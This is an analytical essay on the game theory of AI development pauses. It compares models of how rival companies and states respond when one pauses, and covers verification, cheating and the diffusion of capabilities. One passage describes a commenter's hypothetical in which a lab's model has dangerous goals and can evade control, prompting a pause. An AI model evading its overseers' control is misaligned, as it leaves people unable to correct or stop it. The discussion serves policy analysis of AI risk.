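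In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Both were talking about a pause by everyone, so their answers don't show what either company would do if only one rival stopped.

### A contest between three companies

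In Gan's model of competing companies, each of three companies chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research and keeps to that share until it finishes the takeoff period. Safety research always gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. If company n finishes after Tₙ months, its chance is

pₙ = exp(−κTₙ) / [exp(−κT₁) + exp(−κT₂) + exp(−κT₃)].

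The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much finishing earlier raises a company's chance of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, a company that finishes a year before two rivals that tie with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

A company's payoff is

exp(−H) × exp(−rTₙ) × (B + Πpₙ),

where H is the cumulative hazard from all three companies, r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, B is what a surviving company is worth whether or not it wins, and Π is the prize. Gan sets Π at three times B.

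Finishing a month later reduces a racing company's payoff by 0.25 percent through discounting and by another 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning. The company accepts the delay only if it cuts its own contribution to the hazard H by at least 0.0275. A common rule delays all three companies equally, so their odds don't change and each loses only the 0.25 percent. The rule also cuts the hazard from all three. Because the loss is 11 times smaller and the cut in hazard is three times larger under a common rule, racing companies stop slowing down when a month's delay is still 33 times as useful as it would need to be under that rule.

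Racing companies use 50 percent of their compute for research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the companies themselves, they use 0.06 percent for research, the takeoff takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. Gan chose κ to produce the 50 percent figure, so it isn't a prediction. With a κ half as large, racing companies would use about 8 percent for research and the risk would be 49 percent.

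Gan then holds one company at a lower share and lets the other two choose their best responses. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company is restrained | Risk under a common rule at that share | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 | 30 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 | 27 |

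When one company almost stops, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. This delays them by about two months, because research pace rises with the square root of compute. The company that slowed down takes 69 months to finish, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent.

Most of the fall in risk from 75 to 57 percent comes from the restrained company's own AI becoming less dangerous. Each company causes a third of the cumulative hazard in a race, and the restrained company's third nearly disappears. If its rivals had not reacted, the risk would have been 61 percent, so their slowdown accounts for only about four of the 18 points.

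The figure of 27 percent somewhat understates the effect of one company's restraint, because when the hazard is high, even a large cut in it makes little difference to the probability of catastrophe. Measured in cumulative hazard, that restraint achieves about 41 percent of the common rule's gain. If racing carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75, and the rivals did not react, one company's restraint would lower the risk to about 19 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule.

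### Why rivals slow down or speed up

When one company leaves a three-way contest, each remaining company's chance of winning, p, rises from a third to about a half. Each then has more reason to speed up, because the effect of a head start on its chance is proportional to p(1 − p), which rises from 2/9 to 1/4. But each also has more reason to slow down, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe. The value it expects if it survives, B + Πp, rises from 2B to 2.5B.

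What matters is the gain from a month's head start relative to what the company could lose,

κΠp(1 − p) / (B + Πp).

With a prize of 3B, this falls from 2.5 percent a month to about 2.25 percent. The rivals therefore slow down because they have more to protect, even though the contest between them is closer than before.

With a small prize, the contest effect is stronger and rivals speed up. For a slight slowdown by one of N evenly matched companies, Gan finds that the others slow down if

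Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the prize is smaller. The threshold is 3 for three companies, which is exactly the baseline, so rivals there do not react to a slight slowdown at all. It is 8 for four companies and zero for two, so a single rival always slows down.

A complete withdrawal can have the opposite effect to a slight slowdown. By the same payoff formula, when one of three companies withdraws completely, the other two slow down as long as the prize is larger than B. If the prize were 2B, they would speed up after a slight slowdown but slow down after a complete withdrawal. Nobody has measured the prize or B, so the model doesn't show which reaction a real company should expect.

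Rivals keep going because speed affects who wins the prize. If it did not, companies deciding separately would spend only 0.33 percent of their compute on research, and the risk would be 12 percent. One company's pause does not remove the incentive to be fast. For the same reason, a voluntary promise by all three companies to keep to the common rule would not hold in Gan's model, because each would gain by breaking it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that devices that let companies bind themselves can help in some circumstances.

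Gan's model leaves out several things that could change the result. Companies can't adjust their speed in response to each other. The model also excludes income from customers, although a restrained company would have far more compute to serve them. All three companies are equally careful, so the model can't show the harm done if a reckless company takes over. The restrained company also puts none of the compute it frees into safety research, but its own AI already causes little danger at such a slow pace, so that research would help mainly if its rivals used it.

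If safety research became more productive, rivals would go faster, which would partly offset the benefit. In Gan's model, making every company's safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept the same speed. Instead, they raise research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, and the risk falls only to 66 percent.

### When companies can respond to each other

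*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time, while the safety threshold rises more slowly, at a fixed rate g between zero and one. A firm at the threshold can keep advancing safely at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

As before, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. The possible outcomes depend on λ:

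| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; no lasting joint pacing from a level start |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; permanent racing by both is ruled out |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is how much faster both firms' profits grow if they race together instead of pacing together. When the hazard is smaller than this, both prefer to race. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to the pace of safety, the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α but escapes the hazard while it remains ahead. If the hazard is larger than the growth it gives up, the leader does better by slowing down.

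Between the cutoffs, the value of slowing down depends on the rival. In the earlier example of a leader that lets its follower catch up, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3. These values put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. The leader starts on the safety threshold at a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10.

If the leader races, its payoff is 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If it slows to the pace of safety, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, when both have a capability of 0.30. If both then race, the leader's payoff is 0.3396.

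If both companies pace from then on, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the leader a payoff of 0.3699, about 7 percent more than racing. If the leader can resume racing when its rival doesn't respond, slowing down is worthwhile whenever the chance of a response is above about 17 percent.

Applying the same formulas to a hazard in each of the three regions gives these payoffs for the leader.

| Effective hazard | Leader races | Leader slows, rival keeps racing | Leader slows, rival slows after catching up |
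|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.379 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

At 0.4, the leader does best by racing. At 1.2, it gains by slowing down even if the rival takes advantage.

In the middle region, both firms can keep pacing indefinitely under the threat that if either breaks away, both will race forever. But if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth.

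Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model but makes companies race harder in Gan's. With a constant hazard of 0.45 above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example to 0.2 and 0.4, and the outcome changes from only racing to only pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can advance faster without danger when safety improves faster, so they give up less by holding back. In Gan's model, faster safety progress reduces the danger at any speed, so companies gain less from slowing down. A company that pauses and publishes its safety research therefore cannot be sure whether this will lead its rivals to hold back or race harder.

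*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar division with a simpler game in which two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence. If winning has value W and a catastrophe does harm D, building while the other side holds back is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Above it, each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

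In the essay's main model, however, a company never benefits from holding back if its rival builds. The model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe and that both sides are equally likely to lose control, so dropping out does not reduce the danger. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion when the hazard is high because the leader in their model can slow down while still ahead, which lowers the danger for both sides. The essay's writer adds in a comment that pausing alone can also be the best choice if a loser's AI could cause a catastrophe.

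Exploratory results from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment weakly support the guess that rivals relax when one company slows down. With other factors held constant, the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. Players were also more likely to switch to the safe option after the opponent chose the safe one.

The researchers also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk of a setback was 10 percent, the best strategy was to always choose the unsafe option. At 60 percent, it was to start with the unsafe option and then respond to the opponent, and at 90 percent, it was to start with the safe option and then respond. As in Fudenberg and Koh's game, restraint became more attractive as the risk rose.

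### Restraint that rivals cannot see

A company can respond to a slowdown only if it knows about it. AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about a change of pace months late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. A company that secretly breaks off joint pacing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out.

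Joint pacing fails regardless of this lag when the effective hazard is very low, and can survive any lag when the hazard is very high. In between, it survives only if the lag is short. With the example's parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. By then the secret racer would have a lead of about 0.30, three times the leader's initial advantage, and its rival couldn't take that lead back by starting to race too.

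The model may understate the problem, because it assumes that an AI system poses no danger until the company deploys it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as METR, follow progress inside companies, which would shorten the lag and so make restraint possible in more cases. Anthropic raised the same concern about secrecy in June 2026, warning that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026).

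Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* considers companies that can stop advancing their technology but can never restart. It assumes that only advancing the most capable technology is dangerous, so a company that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. If the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, a company continues regardless of what its rival does. If the risk is high, it wants to stop only if its rival stops too.

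When each company sees the other's decision immediately, neither will go past the point where further progress is not worth the risk even for a company whose rival has stopped for good. Either company can therefore stop at that point and count on the other to follow. If a company stops earlier, its rival does not immediately follow and may continue alone, at least as far as a company with no competitors would have gone.

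If a company takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, it keeps advancing in the meantime, and the rival loses ground for little benefit. Neither company then wants to stop first, and in some equilibria neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. When detection is fast enough, both eventually stop, but each tries to stop second.

Companies may also suspect that a rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh model a version where each company would prefer to stop immediately if the other did too. They find that too little trust always leads to a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both an immediate stop and an endless race are equilibria. When trust is high, two companies that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, better monitoring can at first discourage an immediate stop, because companies become more inclined to wait for proof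 that the other has stopped. Stopping at once becomes worthwhile again only when monitoring is fast enough.

These results give a paused company a reason to prove that it has paused. Carlsmith makes a similar argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: if mutual restraint is possible, each side makes it more likely by credibly showing that it will do its part.

### A pause as a public warning

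Besides affecting rivals through the race itself, a pause could change what governments, investors and the public believe. A company that warns about its own products may seem to be advertising their power, but less so if it gives up a large part of its value to act on the warning. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

*Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, describes a fictional pause in which Anthropic stops training new models, keeps its existing services running and sets no date to resume. In the story, AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in market value within two days, and Anthropic loses an estimated $150 billion to $250 billion. A bill to halt data centre construction gains eight sponsors in Congress. Five governments call for emergency negotiations, and China expresses deep concern.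 Some of Anthropic's staff look for jobs at rivals, and a critic suspects that the company wants rules that would lock in its advantage.

The story is not evidence that any of this would happen. Its writer wanted to challenge the claim that a pause would only let worse developers move ahead. In the formal models, however, a public warning could matter. If it convinced rivals that the hazard was higher than they had thought, racing might stop being their best response. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a rise in the effective hazard from 0.9 to 1.2 would be enough. Regulation could have a similar effect in Gan's contest by making the prize depend less on speed. But staff who left would take their knowledge with them, which could speed up the rivals that hired them.

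Several replies to the story argue that sacrifice alone would not persuade anyone. One commenter expects that Anthropic would pause only if something specific frightened it, and that other companies would respond only to evidence their own experts found frightening. In the story, Anthropic says little more than that its safety techniques are not yet adequate. The commenter compares this to the OpenAI board's vague explanation for firing Sam Altman in 2023, which failed to win support. But publishing better evidence might show rivals how to build the capability that caused the alarm.

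In another reply, Thomas Kwa says he thinks the paused company's safety research would collapse because it could no longer afford the compute, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind might neither pause nor spend more on safety. The story's writer answers that research on existing models should cost much less than large training runs, and guesses that the company's products might stay competitive for six to 12 months.

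In a scenario Kwa finds more plausible, Anthropic has a two-month lead and discovers that its best model is close to being able to cause a catastrophe by itself, has dangerous goals and can evade control. It spends a month trying less drastic remedies, and none works. It then announces an indefinite pause while it still has a month's lead, when pausing would put the most pressure on other companies. Outside evaluators check the evidence, Anthropic presents it to the other leading companies, and its chief executive takes a draft policy to Congress. Anthropic would be persuading others mainly with the evidence, and the pause would show that it believes that evidence.

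A third commenter proposes a way to find willing partners before anyone pauses. Each chief executive could privately register that they were worried enough to discuss a pause but not to pause alone, and if at least two did, the system would connect them. This would address the trust problem in *Racing to Ruin* without requiring any company to give up its lead. It might also run into antitrust law, which could prevent companies from agreeing to pause together, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

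Rivals could also respond to a warning by asking governments to act while continuing to develop AI themselves. In June 2026, the same week that Anthropic called for a coordinated pause, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A company could sincerely hold that view and still continue at full speed until a law stopped it.

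The story's writer concedes that its governments react too quickly and that so many favourable reactions are unlikely to happen together. The writer puts the chance of adequate legislation below 50 percent even if governments make a serious effort. But a pause may be worthwhile at much lower odds. In the earlier illustration of the replacement argument, a roughly 5 percent chance that every developer would stop was enough.

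## What does a rival state do when one state pauses?

A government can slow every company on its own territory, but it cannot force a rival state to join the pause. Whether the rival joins depends largely on how much it fears a catastrophe and whether it thinks its own restraint would make one less likely.

### Four possible outcomes

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose once between racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which is safe. A state that pauses gives up 0.15 of capability relative to a racing rival but can still finish first. Only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe.

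The leader wins with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−d/σ)],

where σ is technical uncertainty and d is the capability gap after allowing for any pause. If both states make the same choice, d is the original gap, Δ. It falls to Δ − 0.15 if only the leader pauses and rises to Δ + 0.15 if only the follower does. When σ is small, the state with the advantage almost always wins.

As before, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

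C ≥ (W/0.15) × [1 − exp(−0.15/σ)] × Q − 1.

If the rival races, the state does best to pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × [exp(0.15/σ) − 1] × Q − 1.

Q is larger for the follower than for the leader, so the follower has to fear catastrophe more before it will pause.

These conditions produce four outcomes. Three appeared earlier: both race (Preemption), both pause (Safe Harmony), or the leader pauses while the follower races (Subversion). In the fourth, Trust, each state does best by matching the other, so both racing and both pausing are equilibria. The table applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.1.

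| Cost of catastrophe, C | States are level | Leader is ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

With this σ, Trust occurs only when the gap is below about 0.13, and Subversion only when it is above that. This threshold is slightly below the 0.15 of capability that a state loses by pausing, so a leader pauses against a racing follower only if its lead is at least about as large as that loss.

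### When the leader pauses and the follower races

At a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses regardless of what the follower does if C is above 1.35, and the follower races regardless of what the leader does if C is below 3.56. Between those values, the only equilibrium is a unilateral pause by the leader. The payoffs at C = 2, with the leader's listed first, show why.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
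|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

If both states race, the leader wins 88 percent of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If only the leader pauses, its chance of winning falls to 62 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 5.7 percent, because only the follower's AI is dangerous and the follower wins 38 percent of the time. The leader accepts a lower chance of winning because any victory it gets will be safe. The follower gains from the leader's pause, and gains more by racing than by pausing too.

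The leader would much prefer a joint pause. If it could commit itself to race whenever the follower raced, the follower would get −0.20 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it would pause. But the follower has no reason to believe the threat. Once the follower is racing, the leader gets 0.51 from pausing and only 0.45 from racing, so a leader known to be cautious cannot deter its rival by threatening to race.

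Lower stakes make the follower easier to persuade. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the follower joins the pause when C reaches 2.19. Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers that threshold to 1.57, because racing then improves the follower's chances less.

Each state acts on its own view of how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. A leading state that thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good will pause, but a follower that puts the ratio at one will still race. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. Much of this evidence is American or British, so it is better evidence that the United States might pause than that China would follow.

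The model also assumes that a state loses 0.15 of capability by pausing, however long the pause lasts, and that the contest ends when one state succeeds. The leader could lose more than that in a long pause.

### Can a shared catastrophe fail to deter?

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, two states are about to deploy very powerful AI. The AI is worth V if it works, which happens with probability π, and the state that comes second gets a share S of that value. Deployment costs I, and a catastrophe does harm D to each state. The payoffs are

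deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term for catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels, as described earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 1, π is 0.85, I is 0.1 and the loser gets nothing. Deploying first yields 0.75 − 0.15D and coming second yields −0.15D, so deploying first is better by 0.75 whatever D is. When D is above 5, the state expects a loss from deploying first but does it anyway, because it expects a bigger loss from coming second. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it gets wider as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

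Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that does not strike first may avoid war altogether. In that case, it suffers the harm of war only if it strikes, so a first strike becomes less attractive the more destructive the war would be.

Tan differs from Roussel and colleagues on what happens when one state pauses. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe, so pausing does not reduce the risk. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses may still win, and that its victory is safe. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.2, Tan's assumption is nearly right for the follower but badly wrong for the leader. If the leader races, the follower's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 14.6 percent, because the leader wins almost every time. If the follower races, the leader's pause cuts it from 15 to 5.7 percent.

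Tan's formula gives a different answer if a paused leader can still win. Suppose a follower knows that, if it waits, the leader will deploy completely safe AI. Waiting then yields zero instead of −0.15D, so a large enough catastrophe deters the follower, which deploys only if D is below 5. A leader therefore gives a follower that fears catastrophe a reason to wait if it pauses to make its AI safer and can still finish first, but not if it withdraws from the contest.

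Tan contrasts this situation with a model from the research organisation RAND. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between ordinary development and a faster kind that neglects safety. In the model, countries tend to race when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the countries in the RAND model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already in it. On that view, a state that wants its pause to influence a rival has to pause before the rival is committed to deploying.

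Tan's result can get worse when a state believes it is more careful than its rival, because a larger D then gives it more reason to deploy first. With D at 10 and a perceived safety advantage of five percentage points, the gain from deploying first rises by 0.5, to 1.25. Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first. In the example with equal safety, promising the loser 45 percent of the value would make coming second slightly better than winning.

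### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Anyone who models an AI race as a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt) rather than a prisoner's dilemma is predicting that a rival will respond to a visible pause by joining it instead of continuing to race.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats AI competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure for as long as its rival continues. The formula has no term for catastrophe because, the paper argues, domination by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI is a future one.

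Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger case in 2024, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. He accepts that both governments may take the danger seriously, but argues that they will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently. Each will fear that the other is about to break away, so he expects any arms control agreement to be very unstable. Hunter Ash, in a 2026 post quoted in the same essay, adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas people worried about AI think that building superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. If a rival secretly succeeds, a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with.

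According to the essay, fear of losing does not affect whether a state would race against a rival that pauses. The state's choice depends only on whether the chance of catastrophe is below the threshold given earlier, which reflects how bad a catastrophe would be compared with winning.

The reply is correct, but the more a state fears losing, the more it needs to trust its rival before pausing. In the essay's model, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause when it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to do the same. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 percent. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Joint restraint is an equilibrium, but frightened governments may not trust each other enough to choose it.

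Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence imply that each state would prefer that nobody build it. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. A rival facing permanent defeat would then have reason to attack before the project was finished. Progress fast enough to create such an advantage would also leave little time to learn how to control the technology. The few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end American democracy.

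Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar result by starting with the payoffs that advocates of racing assume and adjusting them for one argument at a time. The table shows a state's payoff in each case, with Katzke and Futerman's illustration in the last row.

| Argument taken into account | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Best answer to a visible pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
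| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race |
| Racing is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Either |
| Cooperation brings its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Pause |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Pause |

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's analysis, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma only when they add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, which are the hardest to predict. The danger of a two-sided race, which gets most of the attention in this debate, is not enough to change the game. Even after they account for doubts about dominance, a state that races never does worse than one that pauses. They also set aside the possibility that extinction is much worse than defeat by a rival. Including it would further lower the payoff from a two-sided race, perhaps below the payoff from pausing alone.

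In every row, a state that pauses alone gets a payoff of zero. In the first two rows, a state that pauses first can expect to stay at zero, because its rival has no reason to join. In the last two, the rival would join if it could see the pause and believed it would last. If the states must choose without seeing each other's decision, pausing has the higher expected payoff when the chance that the rival pauses is above a third on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, and above a ninth on Katzke and Futerman's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs means much, so these fractions are illustrative.

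In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, pausing requires far more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. If it cares only about survival, it will build unless it is more than 90 percent sure that China would hold back too. If it put its own risk of losing control at 50 percent, it would need to be only 50 percent sure. The trust a state needs before pausing first therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks its own project is.

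A paused state could also try to deter its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage, hack or ultimately bomb any project that comes close to superintelligence. A follower that raced past a paused leader would face this threat. But the threat could lead to war, particularly if better defences ruled out methods quieter than bombing, and better algorithms might eventually let a state do without large, visible data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about whether states should try it.

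### How an agreed pause becomes one-sided

If two states agree to pause together and one secretly continues, the other is pausing unilaterally without knowing it. Gan studies this case using the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma example at the start.

A country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If the other country finds out and restarts, both are racing and the cheater gets 1.0. Honest pausing gives 2.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification can be far from perfect and still deter cheating. At that minimum level of monitoring, though, a country that cheated anyway would avoid timely discovery about 68 percent of the time.

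Discovery is timely if it comes before the cheating state has caught up. Monitoring produces findings at random, at a rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − exp(−mw). For this chance to reach 32 percent, m must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the time available doubles the required rate of findings.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. A country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will accept monitoring only if m is at most 0.056. The smallest m that prevents cheating reaches this limit when the time available is 6.9 months. With less time than that, a country would rather race than accept enough monitoring to prevent cheating.

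The longer both countries obey a pause, the less time the follower would need to catch the leader if it then cheated. Their capabilities stay frozen, but Gan assumes that their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. After two years, the follower would have 16 times as much compute as at the start, which would make its own research four times as fast. It could then catch the frozen leader in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the visible gap in capabilities had not changed.

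| Months into the pause | Months available to respond | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the payoff from cooperating drops below the 1.0 available from racing. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would consider it worthwhile. A fixed deadline for catching cheats also fails, because discovery within ten months is soon enough at the start, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before the ten months were up.

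The date is very sensitive to the inputs.

| Change | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Follower gets 41 percent of its progress from diffusion, not 81 | 2.5 |
| Follower is six months behind with equal compute and no diffusion | never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

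A stronger follower shortens the agreement because it catches up sooner. Shared safety research lengthens it by making the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. The leader can also cheat. If 12 months' worth of secret full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the follower runs out of time to respond first, and cooperation ends at month 12.4.

Gan made up the payoffs and the monitoring cost, so month 18.9 is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The game treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in the 36-month pause described earlier, the overtaken leader still finished first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating. Even with enough monitoring, it remains an equilibrium for both countries to race, so an agreement that could hold may still fail because each side expects the other to break it.

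The agreement also depends on a believable threat to restart. In the example, a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait. But with the risks from Gan's main calibration, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather fall behind than race. The follower could then cheat knowing the leader would not restart, and no amount of monitoring would stop it. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, when safety research has made racing less deadly. At the baseline monitoring cost, the countries would cooperate only from then until month 10.4. If a race carried a 28 percent risk, the threat would be believable from the first day, but a joint pause would be worth so much less that cooperation would end at month 0.1.

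## Does delay let more actors reach dangerous capabilities?

A long pause can give countries and companies that were too far behind to compete when it began time to reach dangerous capabilities. Better algorithms and chips make any given capability cheaper to develop, people take methods from one developer to another, and models leak or are released publicly. If the leader makes no progress during the pause, it may face many rivals when it resumes instead of one or two.

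### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the basic mechanism. An investment of i dollars buys an amount of computation f_h(i), and a training run of that size produces a model with performance

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Better chips and better algorithms make a given level of performance cheaper to reach, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). They also increase the performance an actor can get from a given budget (the performance effect). The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

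Normally the developer with the largest budget reaches a new capability first, and has moved on by the time smaller developers get there. But if performance reaches a ceiling, the leader can no longer use falling costs to get further ahead, while the others can still use them to catch up. Pilz and colleagues applied this argument to tasks that AI already does almost perfectly, such as reading handwritten digits. A pause similarly limits the leader's performance, but its rivals can exceed that limit.

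### How fast does the cost fall?

For years, the usual estimate was that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell about threefold a year, a figure based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). Most newer estimates are higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess for all training, including the later stages that teach models to reason. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the price of running models rather than training them.

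| What falls | Reduction per year | Range given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for initial training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Training compute, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 for the following year | MIRI |
| All training compute | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | Epoch AI |
| Price of running a model with a fixed test score | 5- to 10-fold | about 3-fold from algorithms alone | Gundlach and colleagues |

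The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose their training compute and few tests stay hard for long enough to show a trend. Hardware is also getting cheaper, in addition to the savings in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023.

These rates give a rough idea of when smaller developers could match a paused leader. If software cuts the compute needed by a factor of a each year and chips get 1.49 times better per dollar, a developer with 1/k of the leader's budget needs

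ln(k)/ln(1.49a) years

to build what the leader can build today. The table gives this delay in months.

| Yearly reduction from software | Half the leader's budget | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6 | 18 | 37 |
| 10-fold | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 20-fold | 2 | 8 | 16 |

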